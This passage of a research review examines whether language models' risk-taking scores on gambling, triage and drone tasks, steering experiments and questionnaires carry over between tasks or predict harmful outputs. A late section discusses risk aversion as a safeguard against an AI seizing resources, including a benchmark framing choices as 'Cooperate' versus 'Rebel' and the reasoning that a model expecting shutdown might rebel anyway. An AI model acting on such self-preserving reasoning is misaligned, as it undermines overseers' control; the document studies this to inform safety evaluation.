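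log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx

Here Y is the decision category, x is the danger rating divided by 100, and θₖ sets how common the categories up to k are when x is zero. The slope β is negative if the model's decisions become more cautious as its danger ratings rise. The fitted equation gives an expected category for every danger rating, and the model's risk score is the average of these from x = 0 to x = 1.

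Suppose two models both rate a market's risk at 70, but one puts 10 per cent of its money in the volatile asset and the other puts in 50 per cent. If they differ like this at other ratings too, the second gets a higher score. A third model might also invest 50 per cent, but only because it rated the same market's risk at 20. Its large investment wouldn't by itself indicate a greater appetite for risk.

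The models were fairly repeatable within each task. When Sun and colleagues presented the same conditions 30 times, decisions made at a similar danger rating fell into the most common category 80 per cent of the time for Grok 4, on average across tasks, and almost 100 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model then played 100 new trials per task, which gave these ranks from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6):

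| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

### Leaving out Grok 4

Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks. Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017) for these five models, leaving out Grok 4. The same calculation for all six models gives a W of 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10.

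The triage and investment tasks rank all six models identically, but the drone task's ranking has a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.33 with theirs. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that two tasks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Grok 4 moves from one end of the ranking to the other in the drone task, which reverses five of the 15 pairs, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. The more familiar Spearman correlation is 0.14 because it gives more weight to such large moves.

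Chance is unlikely to explain why the other five models keep the same order in all three rankings. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so three random rankings would match with a probability of 1 in 14,400. Leaving out the one model that breaks the pattern makes a chance match easier to find, but even allowing for the choice of which model to drop, the probability is at most 6 in 14,400, or 1 in 2,400.

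The exclusion is a bigger problem for someone who wants to use the result. An evaluator who had only triage scores and wanted a cautious drone pilot would have picked Grok 4, the most aggressive pilot of the six. Grok 4 was also the least consistent model within the triage task, which was perhaps a warning sign, but one case isn't enough to establish a general rule.

The drone task is also the hardest of the three to interpret. The scoring treats moves up or down as corrections for wind, but the wind pushes the drone along its row, so those moves can't correct for it. A pilot that often changes rows may just be going around walls. The model rates the danger after the flight, when it can see how often it crashed, so a reckless pilot may rate the environment as dangerous because of its own collisions. Grok 4's reversal could therefore come from a flaw in the task, but then the agreement of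 the other five models on that task would be hard to interpret too.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences. The people's scores ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models' scores were bunched near the human average, so two models with different ranks may have behaved almost identically. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the people kept their ranks across the three tasks, which would have been a useful comparison because people's ranks on behavioural tasks usually change a lot between tasks.

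### A rating habit that would look like a risk attitude

Separating perceived danger from the decision works only if the danger rating is accurate. In all three tasks, 0 means safe and 100 means dangerous, and Sun and colleagues do not describe a version with a reversed scale. A model that tends to give high numbers would therefore rate everything as more dangerous than it would on a reversed scale.

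Suppose a model's average decision falls steadily from category 5 when it sees no danger to category 1 when it sees the greatest danger, which gives it a risk score of 3. If the model then rates the danger 10 points too high in every case but makes the same decisions, a decision it made at a danger of 50 counts as one made at 60. It seems to accept more risk at every level of danger, and its score rises to about 3.4. Overrating danger this way would raise its score in all three tasks, so models could keep their ranks across tasks without having any general attitude to risk. The triage scale makes this problem worse because the high numbers on it are also the risky decisions.

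Nothing shows that this happened, but response bias needs ruling out because Meyer and colleagues found that it explained most of the differences between models on personality questionnaires. Researchers could rule it out by reversing the danger and urgency scales independently, each on half the trials.

### Changing a model from the inside

The test must also check whether a change that makes a model bolder in one task makes it bolder elsewhere. The change could be made through the prompt, but a prompt about risk may mean something different in a card game than in a questionnaire. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* instead made the same change inside the model during both.

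As a language model reads, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can record these numbers for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a direction inside the model that points from "cautious" to "bold". They then add it back while the model does something else:

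h′ = h + α × σ × v

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, σ is how much the model's activity normally varies along that direction, and α is the dose. A positive dose should make the model bolder and a negative one more cautious. The effect is the difference between the results at the two doses.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the CCT and BART, the models stated in advance how many cards they would turn or pumps they would make. The outcome was the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum, calculated from the probabilities that the model gave each number. The models also answered the DOSPERT questionnaire and a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The Big Five questionnaire has no items that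 mention risk, so the researchers combined its five scores according to the profile of people who report taking more risks.

Adding any vector to a model disturbs it a little. The researchers therefore also tried eight random directions per model and expressed each effect as a multiple of the standard deviation of the random effects. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. They built their steering vectors from four sources:

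- **Own choices:** the contrast between card boards on which the model would turn many cards and boards on which it would turn few, with an equivalent contrast for BART.
- **Task instructions:** commands such as "Take maximum risks" against commands to be careful, and statements of intent about the game.
- **Risk descriptions:** people who go skydiving without hesitation, for example, against people who avoid dangerous sports.
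- **Personality profiles:** curious, outgoing and careless people against conventional, quiet and careful ones, with no mention of risk.

The table shows the median effects. The effects on behaviour are on the task that the vector came from, where it came from one.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
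| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the last two sources passed the threshold on self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of 40 on behaviour. Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it turn more cards. The effect on self-report probably didn't come from a general push towards high ratings, since it was similar on DOSPERT, which has no reverse-keyed items, and on the personality questionnaire, where 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed.

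### Seven per cent on the other task

The vectors built from a model's own choices are the most direct test of a general tendency. They had by far the largest effects on the task they came from, but their effect on the other task was only 7 per cent as large (95 per cent interval 3 to 13). For example, going from the negative to the positive dose of one vector built from BART choices multiplied the odds of a high answer by about five on BART, but by only 1.03 on the CCT.

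That failure is surprising because, in this format, both games ask for a number and a larger number is riskier. Even a vector that only made the model favour large numbers should have affected both.

Still, the vector may not have captured the model's appetite for risk. The model probably turns many cards on boards with few loss cards and large gains, so the contrast could represent the quality of the board instead. There is no reason to expect a representation of board quality to carry over to the balloon task. The researchers removed twelve surface features from the vectors, covering task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, but not board quality. The own-choice vectors kept 74 per cent of their effect. A better contrast would compare a model's bold and cautious choices on the same board.

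BART also worked less well than the CCT. The models put 98 per cent of their probability on valid answers in the CCT but only about 4 per cent in BART, where they rarely began with a bare number. The BART results therefore describe changes in only a small share of possible replies. This weakness affects both tests of transfer, since both involve BART.

Task instructions were an apparent exception because they moved both behaviour and self-report, but one of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which raises the number of cards flipped even without a taste for risk. After the researchers removed the surface features, the task-instruction vectors kept just 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour and no longer passed the threshold at any dose.

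The researchers tested whether the trait descriptions had failed to change behaviour only because the steering was too weak. They increased its strength up to eightfold, but the average effect on behaviour stayed within the range produced by steering in random directions. They also gave the models the same descriptions as ordinary prompts, which typically moved the answers 11 times as much as steering at the standard strength. With these prompts, behaviour accounted for a median of 15 per cent of the combined shift in behaviour and self-report, compared with 51 per cent for task instructions. Describing a risk-taker in a prompt therefore changes behaviour somewhat, but it mostly changes what the model reports about itself.

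The researchers could also make a model's self-description and behaviour contradict each other, so a cautious self-description is no guarantee of cautious behaviour.

### A vector that reached further

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had more success with transfer in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly offered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model, two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one. Gambles that the model prefers tend to survive longest, so they used the frequency of each kind of gamble over 3,000 choices to estimate how strongly the model prefers it. They then fitted a regression to predict these estimates from the model's internal activity, and used the coefficients as the steering vector.

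The vector changed how often the model gambled in four new choices, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. A vector built from pairs of words about risk and safety had little effect on these choices. This fits the finding in *Representational Control* that trait descriptions did not change behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to rate how risky 150 real-life events were, such as cheating in an exam or forging a signature. Vectors from the gambling choices changed these ratings too, and Zhu and colleagues report that the vectors also affected the text the model wrote about risk. They conclude that the changed preferences carry over to tasks very different from the original choices.

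This is evidence that choices and judgements about risk have something in common inside the model. But ratings of how risky something is, such as forgery, measure perceived danger, which Sun and colleagues tried to separate from willingness to take risks. The vector also worked best at layer 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings, so these results don't show that the same change affected both. The four new choices were also gambles, which makes them a much easier test of transfer than going from a card task to a balloon task.

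### Asking about the game instead of the personality

Asking a model how it intends to act in a specific task may be a better way to measure its risk-taking than asking broad questions. In people, intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with doing it, while broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.2 with specific behaviour. For example, asking people how they intend to play a card task should tell us more about how many cards they will turn than asking whether they are outgoing.

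Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested both kinds of question on 11 models. A typical question about intentions was whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game, and a typical personality question was whether it saw itself as cautious. The models then played the CCT and did three other tasks measuring honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions that varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and strategy in the questions, and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour within each model.

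When the questions and the card game were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with play at 0.22 (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.30). Personality traits did not predict play. Across all four tasks, only three of 88 correlations with personality traits were significant, and two were in the wrong direction.

When the questions and the game are in the same conversation, though, the model can see its earlier answers, and a statement that it intends to play carefully may work like an instruction to do so. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questions and the game in separate conversations. The correlation for the CCT fell to 0.12, a drop of 0.10. The drop was not significant, but its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the true correlation may not have fallen at all or may have disappeared completely. The result was clearer for the sycophancy task,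 where the correlation was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones.

Noise explains some of the weak correlation (0.12) between models' stated intentions and their play in the card game. Stated intentions in one set-up correlated with those in the other at only 0.23, and card play at 0.41. If we treat those figures as reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect between intentions and play is √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31. The underlying link could therefore be stronger than the observed 0.12, but that is little help to an evaluator, who has only the noisy answers.

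Across all four tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-descriptions and behaviour when the two came from separate conversations. Giving the models different characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it did not create a link with behaviour in any model that had lacked one.

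These correlations are within each model, so they indicate whether a model plays more boldly under the settings in which it states bolder intentions. They can't show whether the model that describes itself as boldest also takes the most risks, which is what an evaluator choosing between models would want to know.

### Personality prompts and training on risky choices

Some of the same researchers had already reported in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) that models gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but that those answers failed to predict the models' behaviour. According to the summary in *Representational Control*, prompts that assigned a character changed how models described their self-control but not how they played the CCT.

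Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found instead that changing language models' Big Five traits, especially openness, changed how much risk several of them took. Most of the models were risk-neutral before their traits were changed. The study described their choices with cumulative prospect theory, which accounts for distorted probabilities and losses and which Pedroni and colleagues fitted to people. More advanced models reproduced the human pattern linking personality to risk, while less advanced ones did so inconsistently.

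This isn't necessarily a contradiction. In *Representational Control*, prompting with trait descriptions also had some effect on behaviour, and a more capable model may be better at working out how an open-minded person would gamble. But that skill at playing a character would show that the model has learned which traits go with risk-taking in people. An evaluator couldn't use it to infer how the model behaves without an assigned personality.

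Training can also create a link in the other direction, from behaviour to self-description. According to *Representational Control*, *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on risky choices can come to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The own-choice vectors did not have this effect. One possible reason is that a vector makes a single temporary change, while training adjusts the model itself over many examples and can change several things at once.

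This finding would help an evaluator who suspects that a developer has trained a model on reckless decisions, because asking the model might reveal it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Training on one consistent kind of choice could produce a much stronger tendency than any that normally distinguishes one model from another, so a questionnaire that detects the trained tendency might miss the smaller differences between ordinary models.

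### How both sides could be right

Sun and colleagues compared different models, while the steering studies changed one model at a time. These methods can give different answers about whether risk-taking carries over between tasks. For example, one company's training could make its models cautious with patients and with money through two separate habits, while another company's training instils neither. The first company's models would rank as more cautious on both tasks, but steering one of them to take more risks with patients might not change how it handles money, because no single tendency controls both.

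If that is what happened, the ranks should hold across the kinds of decision for which developers train models in similar ways, but could differ elsewhere. Triage and investment are both familiar subjects of advice, which may be why their ranks agree perfectly. Steering a drone through a grid and playing for points with cards and balloons are more unusual.

The studies also used different models. Sun and colleagues tested large commercial systems, while the steering studies used small open-weight ones because steering requires access to a model's internal activity. Larger models might have a more unified attitude to risk, or just be better at recognising that two tasks call for the same policy.

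The tasks also differ in format. In triage and investment, the model gives a danger rating on the same scale and makes a decision in the same exercise, so a habit in using the scale would affect both tasks in the same way. In the drone task, the model makes a series of moves and gives the rating later. Triage and investment agree best and have the most similar formats, as one would expect if part of the agreement came from how models fill in answers.

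Giving the same large models all five tasks, with reversed scales, would separate some of these explanations. If the models kept the same ranking across the triage, card and balloon tasks, that would be evidence for a general tendency over a shared format or similar training.

Until then, an evaluator has to check each new kind of task directly. For the model that pumps 40 times, a quick first step is to give all the candidates the CCT as well. If that model scores near the middle, its BART score is poor evidence about any other task, let alone about commands on a server. If it scores near the top again, its high risk-taking extends to a second game.

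## What is known about scores and harmful outputs

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that correlates BART, CCT or Iowa Gambling Task scores with harmful outputs across language models. One search was on BART, one on the CCT and the Iowa task together, one on choices between gambles, and two on training models to seek risk. The searches did not cover journal databases, company reports or the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

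Researchers who give risk-taking tests to models tend to rely on evidence from human studies. Coda-Forno and colleagues justify using BART by citing a 2002 finding that people's scores correlate with the risky behaviour they report. Later studies found much weaker correlations in people, and none of them tested a model.

Some of the data needed to test whether risk-taking scores correlate with harmful outputs may already exist. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the same 11 models the CCT and a test of implicit bias, which one could treat as a mild kind of harm. But with only 11 models, a correlation between the two scores would have to exceed 0.6 to be statistically significant.

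The nearest thing to a direct test uses lottery and investment questions instead of balloons and cards.

### Fifty models and a safety ranking

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models in five ways, repeating each question 100 times:

- **Self-description:** the model classed itself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- **Self-rating:** it rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
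- **Gneezy–Potters task:** it decided how much of $10 to stake on a gamble with a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times the stake.
- **Eckel–Grossman task:** it picked one of six options, which ran from a certain payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- **Investment scenario:** it divided $100 between a stock-market fund and a Treasury bond, answering on a scale from 0 to 10.

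They then compared the models' ranks on these measures with a safety ranking published in December 2024 by Enkrypt AI, a company that rates language models. More cautious models tended to rank as safer. The ranking explained 9.1 per cent of the variance for the self-rating (a correlation of 0.30) and 8.4 per cent for the investment scenario (0.29). The relation was also positive for the two gambling tasks, though its strength varied.

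A correlation of 0.3 would be of some use. If an evaluator set aside the ten models with the highest risk-taking scores out of thirty, that group would contain on average about 4.6 of the ten least safe models, compared with 3.3 if the ten were chosen at random.

The estimate is very uncertain, however. If the leaderboard covered all 50 models, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.30 would run from about 0.03 to 0.53, or from −0.11 to 0.62 if it covered only half of them. The estimate is even less certain because many of the models come from the same families, such as the ten or so based on Llama. An evaluator also can't tell from a model's rank how often it produces harmful outputs.

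### Do the 50 scores measure one thing?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona", and their evidence for stability within a task is fairly good. When they multiplied the stakes by 100, the original ranking explained 95 per cent of the variance in the new ranking for the investment scenario, 51 per cent for Gneezy–Potters and 45 per cent for Eckel–Grossman.

The agreement between tasks is much worse. One can calculate it from the averages that Ouyang and colleagues publish for all 50 models:

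| Pair of tasks | Correlation across 50 models |
|---|---|
| Gneezy–Potters and investment scenario | 0.31 |
| Eckel–Grossman and investment scenario | 0.22 |
| Gneezy–Potters and Eckel–Grossman | −0.06 |

Only the first is significant at the 5 per cent level. Some models' choices differed widely between tasks. ChatGLM-6B picked the safest Eckel–Grossman option every time but put 7.4 out of 10 into the stock-market fund. RakutenAI-7B put 8 out of 10 into the fund but staked only $1 in the Gneezy–Potters task. The investment scenario is about as closely related to the safety ranking as to the other two tasks, so its link to safety need not reflect a general attitude to risk.

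The wording of the Gneezy–Potters question may explain part of the disagreement, because a win of "two and a half times the amount" could either include the stake or be paid on top of it. If it is paid on top, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67), so a risk-neutral player should stake everything. If it includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average (0.33 × 1.50 − 0.67), so a risk-neutral player should stake nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, staked $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is possible only if it nearly always staked close to $10 or close to nothing. It may have read the question differently on different runs, in which case its middling average doesn't show a moderate appetite for risk.

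### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Safety training might make models both more cautious and safer, which would explain a link between the two. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues took Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with little safety training, and trained it further on 178 example questions with good and bad answers. The good answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is a refusal. About a third of the examples concerned harmlessness, a third helpfulness and a third honesty. The researchers trained one version of the model on each set and a fourth on all three.

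The table gives the average scores at the original stakes. A higher number means more risk-taking.

| Task (scale) | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Gneezy–Potters ($0–10) | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Eckel–Grossman (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Investment scenario (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

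The version trained on all three sets took much less risk on every task. The results for the single sets are mixed. Training for helpfulness lowered two scores but raised the self-rating and the share invested in the stock-market fund. The helpfulness version classed itself as risk-averse all 100 times, so its two self-reports moved in opposite directions.

Ouyang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model the combined training. Across the five models, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of ethical questions answered correctly was associated with a fall in risk-taking of 2 to 8 per cent of the scale. In the Gneezy–Potters task, the fall was 81 cents out of $10. GPT-4o already answered over 90 per cent of the questions correctly, and training did not change its answers or its risk-taking much. Each model gave 500 responses per task, but the estimated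 relationship is based on only five data points, and Mistral, whose share of correct answers rose most, strongly influences it.

### Caution or a damaged ability to respond

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could override the effect of the training. In the Gneezy–Potters task, the original Mistral staked an average of $8.76 when told to be risk-loving and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. The versions trained only for harmlessness or only for helpfulness staked $9.00 and $8.62, respectively, when told to be risk-loving. But the version with all three kinds of training staked nothing under either instruction, which Ouyang and colleagues interpret as deep-seated caution.

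The figures could also mean that the training made Mistral worse at responding to the question. The honesty-trained version staked slightly more when told to be risk-averse ($4.33) than when told to be risk-loving ($4.01). In the Eckel–Grossman task, it chose option B every time under every instruction, and so did the version trained on all three sets. Either a preference for the second-safest gamble or a habit of answering "B" could produce this result. Listing the options in the opposite order would distinguish the two.

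Training also lowered Mistral's score on a test of recognising sentiment from 70 to 17 per cent, which Ouyang and colleagues suggest may have contributed to its pessimism. The other four models' sentiment scores hardly changed. Training Mistral on 178 unrelated conversations would help show whether its risk scores fall anyway.

In a further experiment, closer to real work, the models read transcripts of companies discussing their results with investors and predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original Mistral to 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training. This could mean that caution carries over from gambles to forecasts. But a forecast of no change and a reply that the transcript contains no relevant information both score zero, so a model that had only become less likely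 to commit to a forecast would get the same result as one that predicted more cautious spending.

### Why moving a score does not validate it

Even if safety training makes models both more cautious about money and less harmful, it doesn't follow that a cautious score predicts low harm. Similarly, fitness training lowers resting heart rate and strengthens the legs, but resting heart rate isn't a good way to choose a weightlifter.

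The correlation Ouyang and colleagues observed across the 50 models may have a shared cause, such as safety training. If the amount of safety training correlated at 0.5 with caution and 0.6 with low harm, and nothing else connected them, caution and low harm would correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An evaluator comparing models with very different amounts of safety training could make some use of that correlation. But it would disappear among models with the same amount of safety training, and an evaluator choosing between recent models from large companies is closer to that situation. Measuring the effects of safety training directly would also make more sense in that case.

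In the Mistral versions, risk-taking scores did not track harmlessness. The harmlessness-trained version and the version trained on all three sets both answered 100 per cent of the held-out harmlessness questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the original. Yet the first staked $3.62 in the Gneezy–Potters task and the second staked $1.05. On the self-rating, the harmlessness-trained version scored 6.27 and the original 6.28, so an evaluator who relied on that score would have thought the training had no effect.

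These are only a few versions of one small model, and the percentages suggest that the harmlessness test had only about 25 questions. A model that answered all 25 correctly could still give bad answers to one in ten questions of the same kind, so the test could have missed differences in harm between the two trained versions. Even so, harmlessness rose from 56 to 100 per cent with no change in the self-rating, which would be surprising if the rating were a good guide to harm.

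### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical ones

Risk aversion might also deter an AI from trying to seize resources for itself. The attempt could fail, and a sufficiently risk-averse AI might prefer a modest but likely payment for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) have proposed training AIs to be risk-averse about resources for this reason, as a safeguard in case other safety training fails.

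Developers can safely train a model only on small gambles, but the choice that matters involves enormous stakes. RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones. Models train on choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then face gambles with prizes far larger than the world economy. The researchers call the safer gamble "Cooperate" and the riskier one "Rebel".

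Before training, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B chose Cooperate in about 2 per cent of the astronomical-stakes situations. This rose to 70 per cent with training on example answers, 52 per cent with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent with a steering vector. Larger and smaller Qwen models, a Gemma model and a Llama model gave similar results. The learned caution partly extended to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user.

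So risk aversion can carry over, at least partly, despite a huge change in stakes. This is more encouraging than the weak carry-over between BART and the CCT, although the gambles here have the same form and differ in size. The best-trained model still took the riskier option about 30 per cent of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard.

The outcome is also a choice between described gambles. No model had tools, a server or anything to seize, and "Rebel" is an analogy for the riskier option. The experiment shows that one kind of gambling score can predict another. It did not test whether either score predicts what an agent would do if it could take resources without permission.

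Even if a model's attitude to risk is perfectly stable, a score from small gambles can also fail to show whether it would rebel when the stakes are larger. For example, one model might value an amount x at √x and another at ln(1 + x). Both prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so both look cautious. But if they had to choose between a 90 per cent chance of $100 for cooperating and a 5 per cent chance of $1 million for rebelling, with nothing otherwise, the first would rebel and the second would cooperate.

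| Option | Value to the √x model | Value to the ln(1 + x) model |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $40 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Even chance of $100 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Cooperate | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Rebel | 50.0 | 0.7 |

The first model rebels and the second cooperates. An evaluator could tell them apart only by testing gambles over a wide range of prizes and assuming that the pattern continues beyond the largest prize tested.

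Even strong risk aversion prevents rebellion only if cooperation is the safer choice for the model. If the model expected to lose everything by cooperating, for example because a developer planned to shut it down, rebellion might be its only chance, however unlikely to succeed, and risk aversion would give it no reason to cooperate.

### Harmful answers that involve no gamble

All of this concerns harm that a model risks in pursuit of a gain. A model asked for malware may have nothing to gain or lose, and whether it complies may depend mostly on whether its training covered such requests.

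*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) claims in its title that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles something the model learned to refuse. A model's pump count has no obvious connection to either error.

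This suggests that a risk-taking score should predict some harms better than others. Skipping a backup lets an agent finish a task sooner but could lose data, so the agent's willingness to take risks may well affect whether it skips the backup. There is much less reason to expect a link between the score and whether a model gives a user instructions for making a poison. A study that combined both kinds of harm in one measure could find only a weak correlation, even if the risk-taking score was useful for predicting the first kind.

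High risk scores can also reflect good play, which complicates their relationship to harmful outputs. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, for example, the models that staked the most were also maximising their average points. Suppose the ability to calculate raises risk scores. Higher scores could then be associated with less harm if that ability also helps a model recognise dangerous requests, or with more harm if it instead helps a model carry out an attack.

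### A race with an option called "Unsafe"

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests some of this in a game about safety, in which players run companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a player chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe moves the company forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader at the end wins 100 points. The probability that the winner then loses everything is a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

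Before playing the two-player version, 341 people completed the Eckel–Grossman gambling task for real money. Their scores didn't predict how often they later chose Unsafe (correlation −0.015, p = 0.79), and the sample is large enough to make a correlation above 0.1 unlikely. Average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 per cent at every level of the gambling score. The score did differ between groups of people with different sequences of moves, so it may have some relation to how people play.

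That result is discouraging for the gambling task, because the same people played both games in one study and both games stated their risks. The other player's last move predicted people's choices much better.

Pham and colleagues assigned the language models a risk preference in the prompt instead of measuring one first. They used six descriptions adapted from the Eckel–Grossman scale. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

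A description of a bold executive is close to an instruction to choose the bold option, and Pham and colleagues treat it as one, not as evidence of a stable preference. The result therefore doesn't prove that risk-taking causes unsafe behaviour in models. An evaluator wants to know how a model behaves without such a prompt, and whether a score taken beforehand could have predicted that behaviour, but this experiment doesn't test either question.

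Whether an Unsafe choice is reckless also depends on the level of risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, always playing Safe earns 59 points. Always playing Unsafe earns an average of 109 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and 12 points when it is 90 per cent. Without a persona, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of decisions overall, but that figure depends more on how often it faced each level of risk than on recklessness.

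Confusion can make a model's choices in a game meaningless. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled 97.4 per cent of the rules correctly, but it worked out the new state of the game after a move only 22.2 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 16.7 per cent of the time. They warn against treating choices in the game as a measure of a model's general safety. The setback in the game also wipes out only the player's own points, so Unsafe development is a poor stand-in for harm to the public.

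### Tests that agree with each other but not with behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of study an evaluator needs, though not on risk-taking. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, they gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people and then examined how the models responded to ordinary requests.

| Trait | Example from the questionnaire | Behaviour |
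|---|---|---|
| Sexism | "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." | Differences in wording between reference letters for men and women |
| Racism | Whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | Whether white users got recommendations for better-off neighbourhoods than Black users did |
| Morality | "It can never be right to kill a human being." | Whether advice on a real-life dilemma favoured a given moral value |

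Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people, which on its own might suggest that the tests worked. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism.

The correlations between the models' test scores and their behaviour were negative or weakly positive for every trait. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against women in hiring. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

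The sample is small, with 16 models left after one couldn't follow the instructions for the behavioural tasks. With 16 models, a correlation of zero has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out a modest positive relation between one of the tests and behaviour. The behavioural measures are also narrow. Sexism, for example, might appear in career advice even if it didn't appear in reference letters. But the questionnaires would be useful for choosing a model only if the correlations were large, and the results give no sign that they are.

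Jung and colleagues also found that many models changed their answers when the response options appeared in reverse order. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in only 19 per cent of cases. These unstable answers may explain some of the mismatch with behaviour, but noise alone would weaken a positive correlation without making it negative.

### How far the criticism applies to a card game

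Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people activate safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. The model gives an unobjectionable answer on the questionnaire but is still biased in the less obvious case. A similar objection applies to any questionnaire. An answer to a question about conduct is text written in response to that question. An agent's conduct depends on its instructions, its tools, what has happened so far and what it can get away with, and the questionnaire includes none of these.

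A card game avoids part of this criticism. Turning over ten cards is not shameful, so no choice is more socially acceptable than another. The game also scores a choice made under stated conditions, whereas a questionnaire scores the model's generalisations about itself. If the main problem with questionnaires is that safety training disguises the answers, games should work better.

But the same feature makes harm harder to predict, because safety training probably affects how a model responds to a request for malware but not how it plays a card game. The test would then leave out the effect of the training that matters most to the outcome. The number of cards might still predict harm in situations that don't trigger the training, such as an ordinary server task with a dangerous shortcut.

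How much a text game resembles real behaviour also depends on its format. The cold version of the CCT is hard to distinguish from the questionnaire item "How many cards would you turn?" In the hot version, earlier choices affect later ones, which is closer to agent work, but the only thing at stake is still a number in the prompt.

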